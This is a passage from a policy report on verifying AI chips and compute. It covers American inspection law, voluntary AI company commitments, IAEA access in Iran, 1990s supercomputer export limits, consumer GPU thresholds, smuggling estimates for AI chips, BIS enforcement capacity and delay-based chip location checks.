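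Model weights need the most protection. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive an inspector could carry in a pocket. Shavit's proposal to compare snapshots of weights with a developer's training records would therefore be safest if the comparison took place on site, on a machine both sides had checked, and only the result left the building. Nobody has shown that such a machine would satisfy both the company's concern about theft and the government's concern about cheating.

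When data-centre space or chips are rented, it is less clear who can let inspectors in. One company may own the building, another the chips, and a third the model running on them. The building's owner can let inspectors into the building but may have no key to a tenant's locked cage. A cloud company can show inspectors its chips, but it has promised to keep its customers' data private. At a nuclear plant, one operator is usually responsible for both the building and the material. A law on data-centre inspection would likewise need to name a responsible operator and require it to write inspection rights into its contracts with tenants and customers.

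The three companies may also be in three countries. Under INFCIRC/153, the duty to admit inspectors depends mainly on where a plant is, so Germany must admit them to Urenco's plant at Gronau even though the British and Dutch governments own most of the company. The same rule would work for counting chips, since Malaysia would have to admit inspectors to a data centre there even if an American company owned it. It would work less well for checking how the chips are used, because a developer in a third country could rent them over the internet and keep its records at home. American law can help with records. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a warrant or court order can demand data that companies under American jurisdiction hold abroad, but the act gives nobody a right to enter a foreign building.

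### American search law

In the United States, where most of the chips are, a company can invoke the Fourth Amendment, which protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho turned away a workplace safety inspector who had no warrant. The law allowed the inspector to enter without one, but the Supreme Court ruled that provision unconstitutional.

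The ruling gave business owners only limited protection. The Court held that an inspector can get a warrant without evidence of a violation by showing that the business was selected under a general inspection plan based on neutral criteria. Random sampling from a chip registry would be one such plan. The inspector can also apply to a judge without telling the company, so the visit can still be a surprise.

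Inspectors in some industries need no warrant. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police found stolen vehicles while searching a Brooklyn junkyard that dismantled cars for parts. The Court upheld the warrantless search because junkyards were a "closely regulated" business. It set three conditions for such inspections: the government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the law must limit inspectors' discretion clearly enough to take the place of a warrant.

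The Court has kept this category small, so it might not include AI data centres. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it refused to include hotels, although cities had long licensed and regulated them. It noted that it had recognized only four such industries: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. AI data centres have a much shorter history of regulation than hotels. Congress would be safer assuming that inspectors need the company's consent or a warrant.

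Congress has already passed laws that provide for foreign inspectors to enter private American sites. Under the law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, American officials first ask a company to admit the OPCW's team. If the company refuses, they can get an administrative warrant for a routine inspection, on much the same terms as in *Barlow's*. A challenge inspection needs a criminal warrant, which requires probable cause. A similar 2006 law covers the IAEA's wider access under the Additional Protocol. American search law therefore does not prevent inspections, though it slows them and would require Congress to write the rules carefully.

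A warrant to count chips would probably not cover customers' files, which have their own legal protections. This is another reason to separate counting chips from inspecting customer data. Counting could use ordinary inspection warrants, while access to customer data could require a separate court order based on specific suspicion.

### What AI companies have accepted

Current rules depend heavily on what companies choose to report. Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and Britain have relied on developers' own figures for computing power, without an independent technical way to verify them. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release, but by agreement with the developers, not under a legal duty.

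In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to this without waiting for others. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

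The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It gives officials no right to enter a building and sets no penalty for a company that dismisses its auditor. It also leaves out Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the five American companies that own most AI computing power. Since OpenAI rents nearly all its hardware, an evaluator working there could examine its models and safety procedures but could not open Microsoft's racks.

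These commitments could still help prepare for compulsory inspections, as the chemical industry's trial inspections did. Evaluators and companies will have to settle practical matters such as which systems an outsider may use and how to protect the model weights. But the chemical companies ran their trials while governments were negotiating a binding treaty, and no comparable treaty on AI chips is under negotiation.

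### A state-run programme that inspectors cannot enter

State ownership does not always make inspection easy. A government organization runs Iran's nuclear programme, and the IAEA's *Agreement Between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency* has been in force since 15 May 1974. Yet the IAEA has not had access to Iran's most important nuclear sites since June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed them.

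Iran briefly let inspectors into undamaged facilities. In September 2025 its foreign minister and Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections after the attacks. By November Iran had given the agency access to almost all of these facilities, with advance notice, according to Ahmadova (2025), in *IAEA urges Iran to allow full verification of nuclear material*. A new war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes. By mid-November the agency reported only a September visit to the Bushehr power plant and no access to other facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026).

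The IAEA does not know what has become of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, so it cannot say whether Iran has diverted it. The stock contains about 265 kilograms of U-235. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of U-235 in highly enriched uranium as one significant quantity, so this is enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors have never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that they were due to visit it the next day, when the attacks began, and that the agency still does not know exactly where it is.

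On 15 November 2026 Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war ended for good and Iran's conditions were met. He suggested that the IAEA's request was probably meant to find out how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Three days later Grossi said the IAEA could not confirm that Iran's nuclear activities were peaceful, Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

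Iran is an extreme case, because few governments have had to decide whether to admit inspectors to sites that other countries had just bombed. The IAEA has called the situation unprecedented. But North Korea expelled inspectors from its state-run plants in 2002 and again in 2009 without having been attacked. In both countries, the government's complete control of the plants allowed it to shut inspectors out.

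The IAEA's remedies are also weak when a government refuses. Its board can demand access and refer the state to the UN Security Council, which it did with Iran in September 2026, but it cannot force entry. A company that refuses is in a weaker position, because its own government can get a warrant, impose a fine or withdraw a licence. Belfield would add the threat of cutting off the company's supply of new chips. Private ownership could therefore make inspection easier to enforce, if the government supports it. If the American or Chinese government kept inspectors out, an international agency would have no more power over its data centres than the IAEA has over Isfahan.

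## What happens when controlled chips are also consumer goods?

A government can make a few large companies admit inspectors, but it could hardly inspect every home with a gaming computer. Consumer GPUs can run AI software and get faster with each generation, so a performance limit that covers only data-centre chips at first may cover household goods a few years later. American controls on fast computers had this problem in the 1990s.

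### The limit that desktop computers overtook

Until the mid-1980s the United States controlled exports of nearly all computers to communist countries. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the American government, dates the first relaxation to January 1985. That month the Commerce Department lifted export controls on early personal computers, including IBM's PC-XT, because factories around the world were making them by the million. It kept controls on supercomputers, which could help a rival design nuclear weapons, break codes or hunt submarines.

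Officials then had to define a supercomputer. In 1991 the United States and Japan, the two main producers, agreed on a limit of 195 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. MTOPS measures a computer's peak speed, adjusted for the length of the numbers it handles. Within two years, workstations were exceeding the limit. When President Clinton first visited Silicon Valley after his election, an employee of Silicon Graphics asked him to raise the limit.

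From 1996 the rules sorted countries into four tiers. Russia, China, India and Pakistan were in the third, where military buyers needed a licence for anything above 2,000 MTOPS. Civilian buyers had a higher limit until August 2000, when one limit began to apply to both. The table follows *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2003), which was written for Congress.

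| Date of announcement | Limit for civilian buyers in the third tier (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, confirms the last increase and counts seven revisions since 1993, which together raised the limit nearly a thousandfold.

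Ordinary processors explain most of the increases. In 1999 a desktop computer with Intel's Pentium III chip reached about 1,300 MTOPS, and Intel expected to sell chips of over 5,000 the next year, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers*. By 2001 most new desktops ran at between 2,000 and 6,000 MTOPS. A home computer could then exceed the 1996 limit for the Russian army, and it was several times faster than the 958-MTOPS Cray supercomputer that engineers had used to design the F-22, America's most advanced fighter aircraft.

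Apple's new Power Mac G4 exceeded the export limit in 1999. In HPCwire's *Apple Tries to Get G4 Export Ban Lifted* (1999), Steve Jobs said that the government classed it as a supercomputer and barred its export to more than 50 countries. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* recounts how Apple used the ban in its advertising before the government ended it a few months later by raising the limit.

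The Clinton administration came to treat wide availability as a reason for decontrol in itself. The White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (1999) calls mass-market processors "not controllable" because they are portable, found in nearly every personal computer and sold in very large quantities through many channels. The administration kept its controls on faster processors that sold in small quantities. A Federal Register notice (2000) justified the 28,000 limit in the same way, as a level officials could realistically enforce.

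A limit that is too low also wastes inspectors' time. A 1997 law required American officials to check on every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after it was delivered to a third-tier country. By January 2002 they had a backlog of about 700 checks, some of them on machines that were no longer fast enough to need a licence. Manufacturers' records were little help. GAO's *Export Controls*, a 1998 audit, found that manufacturers gave the government incomplete information about who used these computers.

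### Linking small computers together

Even a well-chosen limit applied only to single machines. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) judged the whole system ineffective because a buyer could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster. People had already built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from ordinary parts, two and a half times the limit at the time. A research centre in India, a third-tier country, also had a cluster made from such parts.

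Clusters were poor substitutes for supercomputers on some jobs. Scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told the auditors that running a cluster was harder than building one, because without a vendor's software the staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. Goodman and colleagues found that the networks between workstations were 10 to 100 times worse than the connections inside a supercomputer. Clusters did well on jobs that split into independent pieces, such as image analysis, and badly on weather forecasts, where the pieces have to exchange data constantly.

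The government sometimes raised its limit before the market overtook it. It justified the increase to 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that ten companies would be selling servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors by early 2002. When GAO contacted the ten, only Unisys was making one. Commerce had relied on what the industry told it. These servers were not consumer goods, so this last increase is weaker evidence than the earlier ones that mass production defeats controls.

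### A test of what can be controlled

Goodman and colleagues had tried to replace this bargaining with a test. A useful limit had to be above the speed of the fastest computer that a government could not realistically keep from a determined buyer, since a lower limit would fail. It also had to be below the speed of the slowest computer that would make an important military task possible, since a higher limit would let buyers get computers capable of that task.

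They judged the lower figure from several features of a computer:

- its size, since large machines need special power and cooling and are hard to move
- the price of the smallest version, with many more buyers able to afford a system below about half a million dollars
- the number in use
- the sales channels, since a maker that sells through dealers may not know the final buyer
- the ease of adding processors or combining machines
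- its age, since older machines are resold and moved

Computer companies told the authors they would lose track of a model once between 200 and several thousand units were in use. The authors estimated that a popular model became uncontrollable about two years after it went on sale, when a second-hand market had developed.

In mid-1995 the lower figure was 4,000–5,000 MTOPS, and the authors expected it to exceed 16,000 by the end of the decade. The upper figure was about 7,000, where one group of military design tasks began. A second group of military uses was at 10,000. A useful limit was therefore possible in 1995, but by their forecast it soon would not be, unless new military tasks needed faster machines. In July 1999 the civilian limit was 12,300 MTOPS, already above both groups.

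### The PlayStation 2

Sony began selling its PlayStation 2 games console in Japan in March 2000, and the country's trade ministry briefly restricted exports, at first because of the console's encryption technology. In April the ministry added that the parts could be adapted for weapons, according to Hong (2000). Newspapers suggested they could be used for missile guidance, because the console could process images very quickly.

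Japanese law required a licence to export more than $472 worth of such goods. At $376 each, a traveller could take one console abroad but not two, and the maximum penalty was five years in prison. Sony had already sold 1.4 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sony’s High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License*, and planned to ship another six million to Europe and the United States within a year. Within days of the newspaper reports, the ministry simplified the procedure. The trade minister called the console "a general-purpose product", according to DVD Review's *Do they know what they want?*

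The military worry had some basis. In 2010 the US Air Force Research Laboratory built a supercomputer from 1,760 consoles of the next model, the PlayStation 3. But the Japanese rule would have applied even to a tourist carrying two.

### Today's chips under the same test

Consumer GPUs fail nearly every part of the 1995 test. Results for AI accelerators are mixed and depend on whether the item to be controlled is a chip or a whole rack.

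| Feature | AI accelerators | Consumer GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A chip is portable; a rack of 72 weighs over a tonne and needs liquid cooling | A card fits in a rucksack and runs in a home computer |
| Price | About $25,000 for an H100; about $3 million for a rack of 72 Blackwells | $249 to $1,999 at launch for Nvidia's latest series |
| Number | Millions | About 50 million graphics cards a year |
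| Sales channels | Server builders, distributors and some direct sales | Shops, websites and second-hand sales |
| Combining | Designed for it, with very fast links | Possible, with much slower links |
| Resale | Growing as the first H100s age | Routine |

AI systems have become more expensive, which makes them easier to control. Epoch AI reports estimates of $190,000 to $270,000 for a server with eight H100s. This is below the half-million-dollar mark even without adjusting for inflation, so a university department could buy one. Estimates for a rack of 72 Blackwell chips range from $2.6 million to $3.5 million. Its weight and cooling pipes make the rack resemble the supercomputers that vendors could still keep track of in 1995.

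The number of chips is much less favourable to control. Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, enough to fill about 42,000 racks. Computer companies expected to lose track of their machines at a far smaller number, several thousand, but they relied on customer lists and visits by their own technicians. Chips that can prove their identity electronically should be easier to track in large numbers, at least while they are switched on.

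Age also makes chips harder to control. H100s first shipped in late 2022, so under the two-year rule they became uncontrollable in late 2024. A registry that began at the factory might extend that period, but it would come too late for most H100s.

Goodman and colleagues thought controls would fail if the fastest uncontrollable machine came close to the fastest machine on sale. The gap between single chips is narrow, since Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 5090, has about a sixth of the 8-bit speed of one Blackwell chip in a rack. A whole rack is about 430 times as fast as the card. A limit on racks or clusters therefore leaves far more room for consumer products to improve than a limit on single chips.

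### Gaming cards in the American rules

The American chip rules already limit individual chips. In October 2023 BIS adopted total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Like MTOPS, it measures theoretical peak performance. This control does not cover chips that score below 4,800 and are not designed or marketed for data centres.

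Nvidia's RTX 4090, then its best gaming card, does about 660 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Multiplying by 8 gives a score of nearly 5,300, over the limit. An H100 scores about 15,800. The rule let exporters of gaming cards notify BIS in advance instead of applying for a full licence, but Nvidia chose to make a Chinese version, the RTX 4090 D, which has 11 per cent fewer processing cores and scores about 4,700.

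The rule had some basis in how buyers used the card. Workshops in China took the processors off RTX 4090s and put them on new boards with slimmer coolers, so that several cards could fit in one server. Some also doubled the memory to 48 gigabytes. Nvidia's software licence forbids most data-centre use of its gaming cards, but the company can do little to enforce it against workshops it cannot identify.

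If the limit stays at 4,800, cheaper cards will reach it too. Nvidia's second-best gaming model scored about 1,900 in 2020 (the RTX 3080) and 3,600 in 2025 (the RTX 5080). At that pace, its successors would cross the limit around 2027. Performance is rising much more slowly than it did for desktop computers in the 1990s, but BIS would still have to choose between raising the limit and controlling more of the gaming market.

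### How much computing power is in gaming cards?

Jon Peddie Research counted 12.5 million graphics cards in the second quarter of 2026, which implies about 50 million a year, excluding games consoles and most laptops. Most of these cards are fairly weak. An RTX 5060, one of the cheaper recent models, has about a thirteenth of the 8-bit speed of an H100. If the average card had a tenth of an H100's speed, a year's sales would match the combined 8-bit speed of 5 million H100s.

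The large designers of AI chips shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If shipments kept doubling every nine months, the total for 2026 would be about 33 million. Gaming cards would then supply roughly an eighth of the year's new computing power. This rough estimate probably overstates their practical contribution, because gaming cards run at half their rated speed in the more precise mode that training usually needs, and most have 8 to 16 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 on an H100.

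An eighth would still be a large amount if someone could bring it together, which depends on how fast the machines can communicate. When many machines train one model, each works on different text, and they must then combine their changes to the model's weights. Machines in a data centre do this every few seconds. For a model with 72 billion parameters, the changes take up about 144 gigabytes, which would take 16 hours to send over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second.

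Researchers have found ways to send much less data between machines. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each group of machines trains alone for hundreds of steps before sharing its changes, and later versions also compress those changes. In early 2026, a group of participants connected over the internet finished Covenant-72B, a model of 72 billion parameters trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of words). By the usual rule of six calculations per parameter per token, training it took about 5 × 10^23 calculations. Outside estimates for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, are about a thousand times higher.

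The participants in Covenant-72B also used data-centre GPUs. Gaming cards would be harder still to use, because training a model of that size takes over a terabyte of memory, so each copy would have to be split across about 36 RTX 5090s. Those cards would have to exchange data within every training step, and waiting hundreds of steps between updates would not reduce that traffic. Pluralis Research began a run in 2025 that people could join with a single gaming card, but its model was about a tenth the size of Covenant-72B.

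Gaming cards gathered in one warehouse are a more realistic worry than cards spread across a million homes. An RTX 5090 running at 30 per cent of its peak speed would do about 5 × 10^20 calculations in 100 days. About 19,000 of them could pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 calculations in that time, if their owner could solve the communication problem. They would cost about $38 million at the launch price and use 11 megawatts, so the purchase and the electricity bill would both be conspicuous. Matching the computation used to train Grok 4 would take nearly a million cards running for 100 days.

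### Should consumer chips be exempt?

These figures support Sastry and colleagues, who would exempt small-scale computing from controls. Consumer cards now add little to what the largest developers can do, and registering the gamers who own them would be expensive and intrusive. The exemption would weaken control over the use of trained models more than control over training, since a few gaming cards may be enough to run a small model.

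Others would restrict fast parallel chips in general, including those in gaming cards. They argue that governments can obstruct chip manufacturing far more easily than AI research, whose basic methods are simple and public. They also say most computing would be unaffected because these chips mainly serve games, cryptocurrency mining and AI, but this understates the effect on video editors, engineers and scientists, who use the same cards. Ordinary processors and phones also contain parallel circuits, so someone would still have to set a speed limit. Manufacturers can quickly design products to fit just below such a limit, as the RTX 4090 D shows.

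A compromise would leave consumer chips alone unless their production was on course to roughly double. Governments could then cap sales or require designs that cannot train AI efficiently. Nvidia tried something similar to the second option in 2021, when it built a limiter into its RTX 3060 graphics card to halve the card's speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, hoping to leave more cards for gamers. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit, and by 2022 miners had software that bypassed it on most cards. An AI limiter would be harder to design, because games and AI both depend on multiplying large tables of numbers, and many games now use AI to draw their images.

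Many computer owners object to any such rule. Some fear having to register a home computer or accept a device that monitors its calculations. Hobbyists who buy retired server parts would lose a cheap source of powerful machines. Supporters reply that the law often draws arbitrary lines, and that today's data-centre chips differ enough from gaming cards for a limit to be set well above the cards. That reply is convincing for a rule about racks or large clusters, but less convincing for single chips, because American rules have already restricted two generations of Nvidia's best gaming card.

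### Smoke detectors and radiotherapy machines

Some mass-market products also contain radioactive material. Many household smoke detectors use americium-241, a metal made from plutonium, usually with an activity of about 37,000 becquerels (atomic decays per second). In the United States, the manufacturer needs a licence but the household does not, and nobody records which home has which detector.

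Stronger sealed sources, which are capsules of radioactive material, are used to treat cancer, sterilize medical equipment and check welds. The IAEA sorts them into five categories by the harm they could do to people nearby. American regulators track individual sources in a national database, but only those in the top two categories. Licence holders must report each sale, receipt or disposal by the end of the next working day and check their stock against the database every year. There are tens of thousands of these sources, and they belong to hospitals and private companies as well as governments.

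An accident in the Brazilian city of Goiânia in 1987 shows why the strongest radioactive sources need close attention. A private clinic had moved and left a radiotherapy machine in its old building. Scavengers took it apart and sold the pieces, and four people died from the caesium inside.

The smoke detector exemption is safe partly because someone would have to collect about 16 million detectors to reach the americium limit for the second category. But only about 24,000 RTX 5090s are needed to match the 8-bit speed of 10,000 H100s. Exempting consumer GPUs is therefore less safe, and sellers would need to report unusually large orders even if people buying a single GPU remained anonymous.

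Regulators have had trouble with buyers who accumulate smaller radioactive sources. In 2016 American auditors revealed that they had set up a fake company and obtained a real licence for one source in the third category, which the database does not track. They then altered the licence and used it with a second seller. The two sellers together agreed to supply enough material to reach the second category, but each saw only one permissible order. An exemption for small chip purchases would have the same weakness unless sellers reported their sales to a shared record that totalled each buyer's orders.

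## What have export controls shown about tracking chips after sale?

The American effort to keep AI chips out of China is the closest thing to a field test of chip tracking. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips there. The government tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it extended them to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the existing rules, but it lifted that restriction in July.

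Export controls are a harder test of tracking than nuclear safeguards in one way, because China never agreed to the controls and does not forbid the sale of smuggled chips on its territory. The test is also incomplete, because BIS has no registry of the chips and does not regularly inventory them. The results therefore mainly show what happens when a government controls the first sale but does little to track the chips afterwards.

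### Estimates of smuggled chips

Researchers cannot count smuggled chips directly, so they work from advertisements, press investigations and court cases. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. Listings that mentioned stock averaged about 1,200 GPUs for servers and 400 for separate cards. This implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS considered the data patchy and probably unreliable. It also built a model that multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year.

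Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the same flow in two ways, from chips leaving legitimate trade and from sales inside China. The first estimate starts with cases from indictments and news reports, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raises it to allow for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that about a quarter of all diversion is detected, a rate it bases partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The result is about 530,000 H100-equivalents. For sales inside China, a model like that of CNAS gives about 700,000. Epoch AI combines the two into a central estimate of 660,000 by the end of 2025.

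The table compares these results with an estimate by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk. The brackets give 90 per cent ranges.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

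The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI took much of its data on Chinese sellers from CNAS. Nobody knows the true detection rate. Epoch AI considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible, which is much of the reason its range is so wide.

Customs records offer a more independent check. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The IAEA compares shipments with receipts in the same way for nuclear material. If the $3.2 billion gap consisted entirely of AI servers like those in the largest smuggling case, it would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of Epoch AI's central estimate. But customs figures can disagree for reasons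 other than smuggling, and not every server contains AI chips.

Researchers who count only the chips they can document get far smaller totals. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit, studied six months of government records and identified $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips moving along suspicious routes. It considers this figure almost certainly too low.

### A small share, but a large number

The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's central estimate is 3.3 per cent of that total, with a range of about 1.5 to 8 per cent. By number of chips, the share is 2.3 per cent (466,000 of the roughly 20 million shipped).

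The smuggled chips were a small share of sales, but they had enough computing power for six frontier clusters of 100,000 H100s each. Running at 40 per cent of its peak speed, one such cluster could in a little under five months do the roughly 5 × 10^26 calculations used to train Grok 4. According to Epoch AI, the smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power and roughly matched what xAI had at the time. Many of them went to separate buyers, so Chinese developers could not have built all six clusters.

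Inspectors could easily have detected a loss this large if they had had a complete list of chips and their holders. With 2.3 per cent of the chips missing, a random sample of about 100 would have had a 90 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. Such a sample would have settled whether smuggling was happening at all, which Nvidia was still disputing in 2025, but it would not have shown where the rest of the missing chips had gone.

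### The main cases

Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the computing power on Epoch AI's list. The larger involves Supermicro, an American server manufacturer. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, and two others with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of its servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* describes the case as the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. The defendants face up to 20 years in prison if convicted.

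Prosecutors specifically allege that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China. It estimates that the full amount contained about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s, which is enough to train a model like Grok 4 in about 100 days. If only half arrived, training would take about seven months.

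The other large case has not produced a conviction. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia's staff found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 is more than a third of the imports, and a nuclear accountant would call it "material unaccounted for". The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as chips in transit or storage, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

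Prosecutors have also pursued smaller cases. A plea agreement involving the company Hao Global covers 1,776 H100s that investigators believe reached China. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025, reportedly over chips bound for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. But BIS imposed its largest recent penalties over goods other than AI chips. Applied Materials paid $252 million over chip-making equipment, and Cadence paid $95 million over chip-design software and hardware.

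Most of the known smuggling involves companies buying in bulk, not travellers with chips in their luggage, though large schemes may be easier to find. In 2024 the New York Times found nearly 100 shops in China that claimed to sell banned chips, and one vendor described typical orders of 200 or 300. Even so, close checks on the largest foreign buyers could have caught most of the known smuggling.

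### What Nvidia said

Nvidia's statements were a poor guide to the scale of chip diversion. Huang said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In November 2026 he defended Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed by saying that it had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's GPUs.

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia chief Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. He blamed the complicated supply chain between Nvidia and the data centres. He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any chips and said the company had found no proof against Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

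Nvidia had nevertheless already stopped selling to Megaspeed. Its general counsel put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after Nvidia had trouble inspecting some shipments. Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling* dates the listing to June 2025, about 17 months before Huang's "counted every one" claim. Huang said he learned of the listing only later. Outsiders could not check his claim because Nvidia and its customer held the records.

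### How much BIS can check

BIS has a small enforcement staff. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, BIS head Kessler (2026) told Congress that the enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions in the 2026 financial year. The servers in the Supermicro case alone were worth about twenty times that budget. The unit had 25 officials abroad, up from 12 export control officers in June 2025, according to Axios (2025). Kessler described its resources as "spread too thin" and asked for $301 million, 669 positions and 65 officials abroad for 2027. The increase was still only a request when he testified in July 2026.

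The growth abroad matters because much of the alleged diversion passed through Southeast Asia. When BIS had officers in only nine foreign locations, one of them covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*.

In the 2025 financial year BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, nearly all of them after shipment. Officers stationed abroad did roughly 1,600 of these, or about 88 per cent. If there were 12 officers throughout the year, each averaged about 135 checks, or more than one every two working days. The checks covered every kind of good that BIS controls, not only AI chips.

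Detecting the loss of 10,000 chips from a list of 10 million might take about 660 visits a year and 30 inspectors. BIS already makes almost three times as many visits with a similar number of officers, but its officers have no such list to sample from. They also have no general right to enter foreign buildings, and they must record a check as "unverified" if they cannot find the buyer or the buyer will not cooperate.

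The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reports that BIS made 174 post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong in the 2024 financial year, when the United States sent almost 1.8 million exports there. That is about one check for every 10,000 exports, though the total covers all goods, including many that would not need checking.

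The auditors were more worried about how BIS handled its checks. BIS had recorded 642 checks for China and Hong Kong over five years, and 99 were still open, including 23 that officers had never carried out. In 13 other cases, staff had failed to put the Chinese companies on a watch list after an unsatisfactory result. BIS managers learned of the backlog only from the audit. More officers alone would not fix this, because someone also has to read their reports and act on them.

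### Finding a chip by signal delay

An electronic check could supplement these visits. In delay-based location verification, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a chip an attestation challenge, which only that chip's secret key can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and they have to go there and back, so:

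maximum distance = reply time in milliseconds × 200 km ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables take indirect routes and network equipment adds delay. Radio signals travel faster than light in fibre, so an official who suspected a radio link would allow up to 1,500 km.

The method works because an owner can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster. Suppose a company claims that its chips are in Johor in southern Malaysia, and the landmark server is in nearby Singapore. A reply within 2 milliseconds shows that a chip is within 200 km of the server. If the chip were in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, its reply would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre. The company could use a computer in Johor to pass the challenge on to Shenzhen, but the signal would still have to travel there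 and back. To pass the check, the company would have to extract the chip's secret key and use it to answer from Johor.

Locations near a border are harder to verify. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule out a location across the border. Ordinary network delays might cause a chip that is actually in Hanoi to fail that test. Officials can compare response times from several landmark servers, each of which sets a different limit on where the chip can be. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) presents methods that still work if some servers are compromised, but describes network measurements alone as insufficient.

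A successful check shows that a chip with a particular key was within a certain distance at that moment. It does not show who was using the chip or for what, and a Chinese company could be renting it over the internet. Officials would also have to repeat the check, because the chip could be moved afterwards.

A chip that does not respond is harder to interpret, because it might be switched off, broken, in a warehouse or in China. If about 0.45 per cent of chips fail each year, an honest owner of 100,000 chips would have about 450 stop responding each year. Officials could ask the owner to show them these chips. They would have much more reason to visit a company if 50,000 of its 136,000 chips never responded.

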